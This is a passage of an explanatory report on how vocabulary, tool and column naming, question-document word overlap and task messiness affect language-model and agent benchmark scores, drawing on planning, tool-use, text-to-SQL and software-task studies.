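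In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and language models new versions of the Wason task and two others. The paper's current version covers models up to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. The easiest task asked for simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, and the researchers detected no significant effect of content on accuracy. When judging whether an argument was valid, both people and models tended to accept it if its conclusion was believable. On the Wason task, models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, though the difference was only marginal in two of the five models.

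The researchers also tried nonsense words, and the results did not always fall between those for helpful and harmful content. On the Wason task, some models did better with nonsense nouns than with arbitrary rules. On the validity task, GPT-3.5 and another model, Chinchilla, tended strongly to call nonsense arguments valid whether or not they were. Removing the meaning therefore didn't isolate these models' reasoning, and a benchmark made up only of valid nonsense arguments would have given them excellent scores.

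PlanBench, a benchmark that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, applied a similar idea to planning. In one of its puzzles, Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but renames the actions and relations, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and a block on top of another "craves" it.

Models that don't write out long reasoning nearly always fail the renamed puzzles. In tests by Kharlapenko and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B solved 40% of 300 ordinary puzzles and 2% of the renamed ones, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct went from 38% to 0%. QwQ-32B, which writes out long reasoning, fell from 96% to 35%.

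The misleading meanings of the new words probably caused much of these drops, so the drops don't measure how much the original names helped. Kharlapenko and colleagues made 14 more sets of names for the same puzzles, and QwQ-32B's success ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the set. All the sets remove the original names, so losing helpful names can't explain this spread. The model did worst when the new words suggested a coherent story of their own, such as a court case or a year of gardening, and better when the words were unrelated. In another experiment, the researchers added random noise to the model's internal representations of these words in its early layers, and accuracy rose, which fits the same explanation.

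Mystery Blocksworld is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a designer replaced "refund" with "action 2". It tests how a model performs when the vocabulary is misleading, and the result depends heavily on which misleading words are used.

### Eight planning domains with random names

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used random strings instead, and far harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. In Sokoban, for example, the model pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. In Miconic it runs a lift, and in Childsnack it makes sandwiches for children with allergies. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks, whereas PlanBench's tasks have at most five.

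Each model got the tasks in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a validation program checked its plan. The researchers then replaced the names of all the actions, relations and objects with random strings and ran everything again. These are the numbers of tasks that each model solved:

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
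|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none |

The seven models rank in the same order in both columns, apart from the tie at zero, so changing the vocabulary did not affect which model was best at planning.

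Scores fell by very different amounts, though, which changed the gaps between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were four tasks apart with ordinary names, close enough to call equal, but 49 apart with random strings. GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro shrank from 44 tasks to 10.

The ranking is also less stable than the totals suggest. Corrêa and colleagues compared the models with classical planners, search programs that work on the formal structure of a problem and so aren't affected by names. The strongest planner solved 234 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it with ordinary names but lost narrowly with random strings. With ordinary names, GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and another planner, LAMA, solved 204. With random strings, GPT-5 fell 52 tasks behind LAMA. Changing the names can easily change the ranking when only some of the competitors depend on them.

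Model rankings also changed within a single domain. In Spanner, where the model collects tools to tighten nuts, GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks with ordinary names and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31. When random strings replaced those names, GPT-5 solved 38 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41.

Changing the vocabulary can even reverse which kind of task is harder for a model. DeepSeek-R1 solved 19 Blocksworld tasks and 16 Transport tasks (delivering packages by vehicle) with ordinary names, but 3 Blocksworld tasks and 9 Transport tasks with random strings. Vocabulary could also change other effects. Panda and colleagues measured the effect of length with abstract labels only, and accuracy on a procedure about prices and fees might fall more or less as the procedure gets longer.

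Each model attempted each task only once, so some of these changes will be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, which is weak evidence that the strings helped. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall loss of 14 tasks might be rather different in a second run. GPT-5's loss of 53 and DeepSeek-R1's loss of 64 are much too large to dismiss as chance.

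Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its score up partly by using many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so a few of its failures may come from running out of space. Even where the model solves both versions, the renamed one would cost more for an organisation that pays by the token.

### Renaming a few words at a time

The experiments described so far used either all ordinary names or all replaced ones. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave meaningless names to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the relations and actions in 40 Blocksworld problems. The rules and the shortest solutions stayed the same. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an openly available model much weaker than the leaders in the previous table, and checked its plans with a program that carried them out step by step.

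| Share of names replaced | Valid plans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0% to 79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0% to 75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9% to 62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2% to 53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3% to 55.4% |

The top row shows 27 solved problems and the bottom row shows 16. If we treat the two rows as independent samples, the 95% interval for the drop is about 6 to 46 percentage points. All rows used the same 40 problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison might narrow the interval. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The small rise at the end is a difference of one problem.

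Because only the names changed, the experiment gives good evidence that the new names caused the drop. Debnath and colleagues attribute all of the drop to how easily the model could interpret the names, but their results leave room for other explanations. They capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, which may have been too few for a model reasoning with unfamiliar names. The checker also rejected any action name outside the renamed vocabulary, so a model that worked out a correct plan but wrote "stack" instead of the new name would fail. The model never refused a task, but a larger share of its actions were malformed or impossible. Impossible actions suggest poor planning, but some of the malformed ones may be copying mistakes.

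To isolate the effect of wording, researchers need to test the same problems in both vocabularies. In another test from the same paper, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of 40 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of 40 Mystery Blocksworld problems. These scores don't establish that renaming did no harm, because the two sets were generated independently and one may have been easier.

That second test also hints that renaming may change how models rank. Qwen 2.5-14B, a smaller model from the same family, solved 40% of the ordinary problems, more than the larger model, but none of the renamed ones. This is weak evidence because the samples are small and the problems don't match. Still, the stable order that Corrêa and colleagues found may not hold for every group of models, particularly when their scores on ordinary problems are close.

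### If a model fails with neutral words, can it reason?

Mystery Blocksworld became well known because it seemed to show that models don't reason and only match patterns they have seen before. The argument was that renaming doesn't change the logic of a problem, so a model that reasons about the logic should succeed whatever the names are, but models fail when the names change.

The assumption that names shouldn't affect a reasoner is weak, because they affect people. Lampinen and colleagues cite research in which even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the abstract Wason problems, yet nobody concludes that mathematicians can't reason. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree and that it depends on content, in both people and models.

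A model may also fail because it has to work out what the names mean while planning what to do. Obadinma and Zhu (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*. When they replaced the names in Blocksworld with random English words, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 89% to 56% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 92% to 44%. In a much simpler task, where the model only had to guide an agent to a particular object in a grid, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell only from 97% to 94%. The logic problems showed the same pattern, with content mattering least in the easiest task. A designer who tests a neutral vocabulary only on easy tasks may therefore miss the harm it does on difficult ones.

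The researchers then asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess from the task description what each name stood for, using names that another model had chosen to be as deceptive as possible. DeepSeek-R1 recovered most of the meanings, even in tasks where the names had made its plans fail. It planned well when the researchers replaced the deceptive names in the grid task with its guesses. The results for Blocksworld and for o4-mini were similar, though the models recovered somewhat fewer meanings.

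So the model could interpret the rules, and it could plan, but it often failed when it had to do both together. This counts against the simple claim that it cannot reason, because working out that a strange word must mean "pick up" from what the action requires and changes takes reasoning. It doesn't completely refute the view that models only match patterns, because we would also expect such a model to do well once the problem was translated into familiar words.

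Feedback also helps some models cope with unfamiliar names. Obadinma and Zhu let models revise their plans over three rounds, using error messages from a checker. In Blocksworld with random English words, this raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 56% to 80%, but o4-mini's only from 44% to 52%. Agents in real use often get error messages from their tools, so a single-attempt test may overstate how much unfamiliar names would hurt performance in practice, at least for some models.

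Unfamiliar words don't always matter much. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model draws better inferences from facts in its prompt or from facts it has been trained on. To keep out what the model already knew, the researchers took real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words of four or five letters, so "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". They used sound combinations that are plausible in English because models can have trouble with odd strings of letters. The main model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, readily drew inferences from the reworded facts when they were in its prompt, and the researchers concluded that unfamiliar words were not "the primary bottleneck" on its performance.

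The researchers qualify this later in the paper. In a separate dataset about fictional celebrities, the model answered almost perfectly when its prompt contained all the facts. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, its performance dropped significantly. They suspect that a model finds it harder to use a long text when it has no expectations about many of the words in it. If they are right, words like "brelt" and "plome" could be harmless in a one-line rule but considerably reduce performance in a twenty-page policy. A designer might then blame the policy's length for a failure partly caused by the words.

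Failing with neutral words shows that a model's skill depends on wording. This matters if the model will have to work with unfamiliar names, though the names in real tools and databases may not be unfamiliar in this way. To show that the skill is missing, a researcher would also have to rule out misleading words, short output limits and copying errors. The early results on Mystery Blocksworld didn't rule these out.

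### If a model succeeds with neutral words, did it work from the rules?

The opposite inference can also be wrong, because a model that recognises a puzzle despite the new names can still use what it remembers about the puzzle.

Corrêa and colleagues could check whether the Gemini models recognized the domains because these models show their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure alone. For example, Sokoban is recognizable as a grid in which something pushes objects onto marked squares, whatever strings replace the original words. The model never identified the other four (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner).

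In the four domains it didn't recognise, the model lost only 4, 1, 1 and 1 tasks, going from 141 solved to 134. In the four it did recognise, it went from 104 to 97, also a loss of seven. If the model depended on recall, it should have done much worse in the domains it didn't recognise. This result is the best evidence in these studies that a model can solve hard planning problems from the rules, without help from names. It isn't conclusive, because a model may use something it remembers without mentioning it in its reasoning.

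GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 show a different pattern. In the four domains that Gemini recognised, GPT-5 lost 41% of the tasks it had solved with ordinary names, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 76%. In the other four domains, they lost 17% and 24%. Perhaps the recognisable domains are the most famous ones, and these models relied on the names to recall what they had learned and couldn't identify the puzzles without them. But the domains differ in other ways, and some may just be harder to keep track of when every object has a random name.

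Random strings can even make a model more likely to recognize a puzzle. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ-32B 15 sets of names, one of which consisted of random strings. With this set alone, the model stated that the puzzle was Blocksworld, matched the strings to the usual actions and finished in about 2,000 tokens, instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers think it had probably seen some version of Mystery Blocksworld in training. If so, other published neutral vocabularies could also become familiar to models through training, so designers would be wise to generate new names for each test.

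New names won't help if the structure is well known, but a benchmark can invent the structure too. *Reasoning Core* (2025) generates random planning domains with labels such as "action_0" and "object_1", so there is no well-known puzzle to recognise. In a smaller experiment, Lampinen and colleagues made up a new mathematical procedure, loosely modelled on taking a derivative, but described it mostly in familiar symbols. A model trained on calculus couldn't simply match the new procedure to the old one, and strange words didn't make the task harder. This seems the better design for testing whether a model can follow an unfamiliar procedure, because a failure is less likely to be caused by vocabulary.

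Whether recognition undermines a test depends on what the test is meant to show. It undermines a test of whether a model can plan from rules alone. But recognising a refund procedure is part of the skill of handling refunds, so a corpus that prevents it may underestimate how well an agent would do in a shop. Recognition can still cause errors in a shop with unusual rules, where the agent may follow the procedure it remembers instead of the shop's own.

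## How do the names used in real tools, databases and documents affect agents?

The experiments in the last section compared ordinary words with neutral ones, but many names in a working system are neither. A programmer may have shortened a name to fit a limit that no longer exists, or two departments may have named the same thing separately. If the shop in the refund example had been trading for twenty years, its agent might meet names like these:

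| Kind of name | Example | What the staff know |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | RFND_AMT | The amount refunded |
| Legacy code | Status 7 | Returned, but nobody has inspected it yet |
| House jargon | "A bounce" | A parcel that the courier brought back undelivered |
| Near-identical names | get_order and get_order_v2 | Only the second includes returned items |
| Several words for one thing | Return, RMA, credit case | All three refer to the same record |

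An agent can probably guess that RFND_AMT means refund amount. It can't guess what status 7 means, but it can at least recognize that the meaning is missing. The name get_order is more dangerous, because it looks like the right tool for a refund and isn't. A neutral vocabulary contains only names like status 7, which are uninformative but not misleading.

### Renaming an agent's tools

An agent sees each tool as a name, a description and a list of parameters (details the agent must supply, such as an order number). It uses a tool by writing the name and the parameters. The description explains what the tool does, so the name should matter only as a label.

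*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models treat names this way. It used 105 user requests and 568 tools, and changed the tools' names but not their descriptions. One version has typing errors in up to a third of a name's characters. Another replaces names with random strings or spells them backwards. A third shuffles the names among the tools, so that a tool called "get_weather" might translate text.

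Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on small models in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*. The table shows the percentage of times each model chose the right tool. The bottom rows show Ye and colleagues' results for GPT-4 and for people.

| | Original names | Typing errors | Meaningless names | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
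| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4 | 80.0 | 77.1 | 84.3 | 60.0 |
| People | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 85.7 |

Meaningless names did the most harm to Llama 3.1 8B, and shuffled names did less. Lee and colleagues think this is because shuffled names still look like the names of tools, even though they belong to the wrong ones. GPT-4 shows the reverse. It did no worse with meaningless names but lost 20 points when the names were shuffled. Perhaps GPT-4 relied on the description when a name told it nothing, but trusted a name that seemed informative. (Qwen2.5-3B did so badly with the original names that its row says little.)

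These figures don't isolate the effect of tool names, because half of the 210 cases in each noisy version change the parameters instead. In the other half, the version with meaningless names renames only half of the tools, so the correct tool has a meaningless name in only about a quarter of all cases. If Llama 3.1 8B had failed all of those and done as well as before on the rest, it would have scored about 44%. It actually scored 31.9%, so changed parameters or meaningless names on other tools probably lowered its score too.

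Some of these failures also have little to do with understanding. Lee and colleagues found that small models often write a plausible tool name that isn't in the catalogue. When they restricted Qwen2.5-7B's output to valid tool names in the right format, its score with the original names rose from 49.5% to 78.1%. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose only from 58.1% to 64.8%. Ye and colleagues describe a related problem in the GPT models, which tend to correct errors in names. If a tool is called "get_wether" and the model writes "get_weather", the call fails even though the model chose the right tool.

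Lee and colleagues also tried to improve the names. They gave a model each tool's description, had it propose a name 32 times and kept the proposal most similar to the others. They reasoned that a model repeatedly produces similar names when it has often seen such names in training. With the new names, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 58.1% to 68.6%. Larger models generally gained less, and Llama 3.3 70B's score on the same test fell slightly, from 75.2% to 74.3%.

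The original names were often poor. In a second catalogue of 199 tools, the method renamed "Figlet", a program that turns text into large decorative lettering, to "ascii_converter". Three people with software development experience compared the old and new names without knowing which was which. They preferred the new name in about half the judgments and the old one in about a tenth. So the "natural" condition in a renaming experiment may contain names that would puzzle a person.

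Better names improved tool choice by about 10 points but made much less difference to whole tasks. In the shop tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the new names raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate by 1.4 points, from 9.7% to 11.1%. These tasks require more than choosing the right tool, and a model this weak usually fails for some other reason.

### When other systems depend on a name

Names also connect a tool to records of its past use. In *TabAgent*, Levy, Shlomov and colleagues (2026) studied this with a small classifier that selects tools for an agent. The classifier consists of decision trees, not a language model, and learns from logs of the agent's successful runs which tools a task is likely to need. Its inputs include the agent's current state, each tool's description and how often the agent has used that tool before.

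The researchers renamed the tools after training and measured how many of the necessary tools the classifier still ranked at the top. If a task needs three tools, for example, the score is the share of those three among the classifier's first three choices. The tasks come from AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated versions of everyday apps.

| New names | Usage history moved to the new name | Usage history lost |
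|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | – |
| Random codes | 79.4% | 55.2% |
| Synonyms | 79.2% | 36.4% |

Renaming the tools barely lowered the score when the usage history also used the new names. When the history kept the old names, the score fell by 24 points with random codes and 43 with synonyms. Levy and colleagues explain that some of the synonyms resembled the names of other tools, while the random codes did not.

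The text of a name can still matter. Without the inputs based on descriptions, only the name identified a tool, and using random codes as names lowered performance by 13.8 points even with the history intact. The results also may not apply to language models, which process names very differently from a set of decision trees.

The result does reveal a problem that can't occur in a newly invented corpus. Suppose an agent has kept notes for six months about when to use a tool called "issue_refund", and the shop then renames it "post_credit". The new name is readable, but the notes now refer to a tool that doesn't exist. An agent that starts every benchmark task without notes or logs has no old references to the tool, so the benchmark would make the change look harmless.

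### Newer models and misleading descriptions

The models in RoTBench are old, and Lee and colleagues mostly tested small ones. Two studies from 2026 suggest that stronger models handle odd names well, but false or missing information less well.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, on tasks that need a single tool call. The models succeeded in 97.9% of the unaltered tasks. Changing tool names lowered the success rate to 93.0%, making descriptions vaguer lowered it to 92.7%, and making neighbouring tools resemble one another lowered it to about 90% (calculated from the average for all three kinds of edit).

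Some models were more sensitive to the edits than others. Across the three kinds of edit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 96.8% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 85.6%. In a separate test of 30 tasks with altered names and descriptions, GPT-5.4-mini completed 21. It completed all 30 when the researchers printed an explicit alias beside each altered name. Adding aliases is an easy fix for a company that can't rename an old tool because other programs depend on it.

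Removing part of what a tool returned reduced success far more, to 14.2%. That figure exaggerates the models' weakness because some of the tasks had become impossible. A person who examined 60 of the altered tasks could recover at least part of the answer in 41, but in only 7 of the 20 most severely altered. Still, it is fairly clear that missing data caused models much more trouble in these tasks than poor names, which they could usually handle.

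The ToolRobustBench experiment tests names in an easy setting. It uses only 16 tools, each task takes one call, and even a vague description indicates roughly what the tool does. In a company with several hundred tools, an agent would have many more chances to confuse two of them, and one mistaken call could affect later steps.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, used longer tasks and ten models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They altered requests, procedures, earlier context and tools, so their overall figures don't measure the effect of names. None of their published results isolates renaming either. But for one model, Hunyuan-3-High, they compared different changes to the tools:

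| Change to the tools | Cases | Fall in success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a description so that it is false | 19 | 21.1 |
| Remove an option from a tool's list of permitted values | 6 | 16.7 |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 |
| Add a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 |

In one case, the false description was that a tool for reading text files could open only certain types of file. The researchers point out that such a tool still works when called, so the agent gets no error message to correct it. An agent that calls a non-existent tool finds out at once. The exact sizes of these falls aren't reliable, because there were so few cases and each group had different tasks, but the explanation is plausible and fits GPT-4's trouble with shuffled names.

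A benchmark with tools called "tool_1" to "tool_20" and accurate descriptions would therefore miss the most serious problem for a strong agent. It tests whether the agent can work without help from names, but in a company the agent also has to notice when a name or description is wrong, perhaps because somebody changed what the tool does and never updated the text.

### Matching a question to the columns of a database

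An agent working with a database often has to find the right names before it can do anything else. The usual test is text-to-SQL, in which a model translates a question into SQL, the standard database query language. An evaluator then runs the query and compares the result with the correct one.

Suppose a manager asks how many opened items Plus members returned in March. The model has to match "Plus members", "opened", "returned" and "March" to particular tables, columns and values. Researchers call this schema linking (a schema describes a database's tables and columns). A tidy database might call the columns "membership_level", "item_opened" and "return_date", while the twenty-year-old shop's database might call them "LVL_CD", "OPN_FLG" and "CRT_DT".

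The agent could easily take OPN_FLG to mean that the customer had opened the item, when it means that the return case is still open. The query would run without an error and produce a believable number, so, as with the false tool descriptions, the agent would see no sign of its mistake. Checking some rows of data wouldn't help, because a column of Ys and Ns would fit either meaning.

In *SNAILS*, Luoma and Kumar (2025) collected schemas from real databases and sorted the table and column names into three levels of naturalness: ordinary words, recognisable abbreviations, and names that few outsiders could interpret. They then made versions of the same schemas with more and less natural names. Models wrote less accurate queries when the names were less natural, even though the data and questions stayed the same.

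Luoma and Kumar also propose a remedy they call natural views. A view presents the same data in a second way, so a company can show the model readable column names without changing the underlying database. This is much like printing an alias beside a tool's name.

Comparisons between tidy and enterprise benchmarks show a much larger drop, but names are only one of several possible causes. Spider, a benchmark from 2018, uses fairly small databases that mostly have readable column names. *Spider 2.0* (Lei and colleagues, 2024) has 632 problems based on how companies use databases, many of which have more than 1,000 columns. Some of the answers need more than 100 lines of SQL. When Spider 2.0 appeared, an agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the problems, which the paper compares with a score of 91.2% on the original Spider. Because the agent used a 2024 model, its score shouldn't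 be taken as an estimate of what agents can do now.

Chen and colleagues (2024) built *BEAVER* from the private data warehouses of real organisations, with queries from actual logs. Models of the time also did poorly on it. The researchers attributed this to complicated schemas, questions that combine several tables, and the fact that public models can't have trained on private databases. Only the last cause is partly about vocabulary, since a model that has never seen a company's data has had no chance to learn its abbreviations.

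The 70-point gap between the two Spider scores therefore can't be attributed to messy names. To separate the causes, researchers need versions of the same database that differ in only one way. They can rename the columns, as Luoma and Kumar did. They can keep the names and add hundreds of irrelevant tables, which would show the effect of size. Or they can keep the names readable but split the same data among more tables, so that the query needs more steps to recombine it.

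Even these separate effects may not be additive, because a harder query contains more names for the model to misread. Suppose a model identifies a column correctly 97% of the time when the name is clear and 90% of the time when it is abbreviated. If errors on different columns are independent, abbreviations lower accuracy by 7 percentage points on a query that needs one column and by 30 points on a query that needs six (0.97⁶ is about 83% and 0.90⁶ about 53%). The errors may not be independent, since a model that works out one abbreviation may find the next one easier. Still, a renaming experiment on short queries could greatly underestimate the harm to long ones.

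A benchmark with columns called "field_1" and "field_2" would have to define each one, or nobody could answer the questions. Those definitions remove the guesswork that makes schema linking hard. Such a benchmark could still be a sound measure of how well a model combines tables, but a company whose database has undocumented column names like OPN_FLG would learn little from it.

### When a question and its answer share no words

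Documents raise a similar problem, because an agent has to find the relevant passage before following it. This is easy when the question and the passage use the same words. They often do in a clean corpus, because whoever writes the question is usually looking at the passage, and a template may put the same noun into both.

Real customers haven't read the policy, so they may not use its terms. A customer might write that their headphones "never really worked", while the policy only mentions goods that are "DOA" (dead on arrival). A search for the customer's words would miss the rule and might return an irrelevant paragraph, such as one about how the returns desk worked over Christmas.

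Levy and colleagues' results give some idea of how much this overlap varies. As a comparison for their classifier, they matched task descriptions to tool documentation using BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. BM25 found between 19% and 42% of the necessary tools across AppWorld's five apps, by the same measure as before. It found 65% on SkillsBench, where agents choose from 195 sets of instructions called skills. Since SkillsBench has the larger catalogue, the higher score probably means that its tasks and skills share more words. A designer who tested a search method only on SkillsBench could greatly overestimate how well it works.

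Word overlap between a question and a document can also hide the effect of the document's length. Many long-document tests put a single fact in a large amount of irrelevant text and ask about it in nearly the same words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes the shared words. In one example, the text mentions that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The text never mentions Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there.

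Most of the models tested did well on short texts, but at 32,000 tokens the majority scored less than half as well as they had on short ones. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the size of the drop is out of date. The experiment still shows that a model can easily find a fact in a short text but miss it in a long one when the question and the fact share no words. The models also had to find the fact in a single reading, whereas an agent with a search tool could try "faulty on arrival" after "never worked" had failed.

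The effect of a policy's length may therefore depend on vocabulary. If a policy grows from two pages to forty, agents' success may hardly change when every question repeats the policy's wording, but it could fall a good deal when the questions use customers' wording. A designer who tested only the first kind of question would conclude that long policies are safe.

A neutral vocabulary makes this problem worse, because invented words have no synonyms. If a policy calls an item a "brelt", the question has to call it a "brelt" too, or nobody could tell what it referred to. Replacing the words in both places therefore guarantees that the question matches the policy's wording, which customers' questions often don't. Neutral words may make the rules harder to follow, as the planning experiments found, but make the right rule easier to find. In a single score for the whole task, these two effects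 could partly cancel out.

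## What is lost when ambiguity, clutter and real users are removed?

Designers of clean corpora tidy up more than names. Even if every tool and column in the refund shop had a clear name, a real request could go wrong in ways that the clean version rules out:

| Kind of mess | In the clean task | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goal | "Please refund my headphones." | "Can you sort out my headphones?" |
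| Missing information | The order has a delivery date. | The courier never recorded one. |
| Irrelevant material | The agent sees one order. | The customer has placed 40 orders, three of them for headphones. |
| Changing environment | Only the agent changes the database. | A colleague issues the refund while the agent is reading the policy. |
| Hidden standard | The right amount reaches the customer. | The team leader also expects a note explaining the decision. |
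| Unpredictable person | The customer answers every question. | The customer ignores a question and asks about another parcel. |

Messy tasks are often harder than clean ones for other reasons too, and they may need different grading, so the most informative studies vary only the messiness.

### Sixteen kinds of messiness in software tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, has tried to measure messiness across a whole collection of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates each model's time horizon, meaning how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Its longer tasks come from HCAST and RE-Bench, two collections of software and machine-learning tasks.

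Two contractors and a researcher labelled these tasks for 16 "messiness" factors. They chose factors that they expected to be common in real work and to affect agents' performance. These are some of them:

- The environment changes even if the agent does nothing.
- A mistake can do permanent damage.
- The agent has no easy way to check its answer.
- The instructions leave out some of what counts towards the score.
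- The agent has to look for information it couldn't have known in advance.
- An opponent exploits any weakness in what the agent does.

A task's messiness score is the number of these factors it has. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, which is messier than any task they tested.

Messier tasks also tend to take people longer, so the researchers compared the actual success rate on each HCAST task with the rate predicted from its length alone. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and the messiness score explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not.

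This doesn't show that adding a messiness factor to a task would lower success by 8 points, because the messy and tidy tasks were different tasks. Some factors are also defined partly by difficulty. A task counts as a "novel situation", for example, only if the novelty is a significant source of its difficulty. Kwa and colleagues add that they picked factors they thought would trouble the models of the time, so the score may overstate how much mess matters in general and may work less well for later models. The straight line also can't continue very far. A task that scored 12 would lose about 70 points compared with an average one, which would put the success rate for many tasks below zero.

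None of the 16 factors covers irrelevant files or contradictions between documents. The refund policy's two conflicting time limits would raise the score only indirectly, if at all.

On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. Messiness affected how well models performed, but the improvement from one generation to the next looked much the same in both halves, at least within the narrow range tested.

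Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that many of METR's tasks are extremely unrealistic, and cites a list of differences from real work that METR itself published. For example, the tasks are scored automatically, in environments that mostly don't change, and they rarely punish a single mistake or limit the agent's resources. This is a strong objection to reading a two-hour horizon as "this agent can do two hours of my job". It is a weaker objection to the trend, because performance on the messier tasks improved just as fast, but these data can't show whether that would still be true at a messiness score of 12.

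METR also deliberately made one task messier. The agent had to find a fact in a set of nested folders. For the messier version, METR gave the folders random numbers as names, gave the files meaningless names such as "my_file", and removed from the instructions any mention of which report contained the answer. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%.

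The original instructions mentioned "the AR report", but the file was called "ARA report". The model often searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed. When the instructions didn't include that name, it searched more widely. Chance could account for a difference of this size in only about a hundred runs, and the names and instructions were changed together. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that what makes a task harder for people may not make it harder for agents.

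### Requests that leave things out

Employees know things about their work that no instructions mention. On five issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff, although the contractors were skilled programmers. Agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the staff's times would predict. A new agent lacks the staff's knowledge, as a contractor does, and a benchmark whose instructions include everything the agent needs hides this disadvantage.

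SWE-bench's problem reports are real, but their writers are unusually careful. Reports on large public projects often follow a template that asks for the steps that cause the bug, the software version and the expected behavior. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared reports from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used versions of the benchmark, with 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of the requests, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with a few extra details such as a link, compared with 7% of the reports. The requests were also mostly casual, while the reports were mostly formal.

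The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests. They used a language model, GPT-5.4, to sort each report's sentences by the kind of information they contained, remove some kinds and rewrite the rest in a casual style. The code, correct solution and tests stayed the same. Each original and its rewrite are twin tasks, meaning versions of a task that differ only in a chosen respect, here the request, so the change in the request very likely caused any consistent difference in success.

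All seven models did worse on the rewritten requests, by 4.0 to 8.0 points and by 6.4 on average. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. Scores fell by an average of 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on requests for new features.

To find out why, Kim and colleagues tested four of the models while changing one thing at a time, starting with the style:

| Change to the request | Average change in success, in points |
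|---|---|
| **Bug fixes** | |
| Rewrite in a casual style | 0.0 |
| Then remove extra details, the software environment and the steps that cause the bug | −1.8 |
| Then remove what the software should do instead | −8.0 |
| **New features** | |
| Rewrite in a casual style | −1.8 |
| Then remove extra details | +0.7 |
| Then remove the reason for wanting the feature | −3.4 |

Casual wording made no significant difference to any of the four models. Nearly all the harm in bug fixes came from not knowing what the developer wanted, which developers seldom say. On average, the models did about as well even without instructions for reproducing the bug.

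Part of the 8-point fall may be due to the marking. Suppose a developer reports that the refund calculator crashes on an empty order but doesn't say what it should do instead. Returning zero or displaying an error message would both be sensible. The tests come from the original solution and may accept only one of these, so an agent that chose the other would fail even though the developer might have been happy with it. Removing information makes the task harder, but it can also make the marking less fair, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

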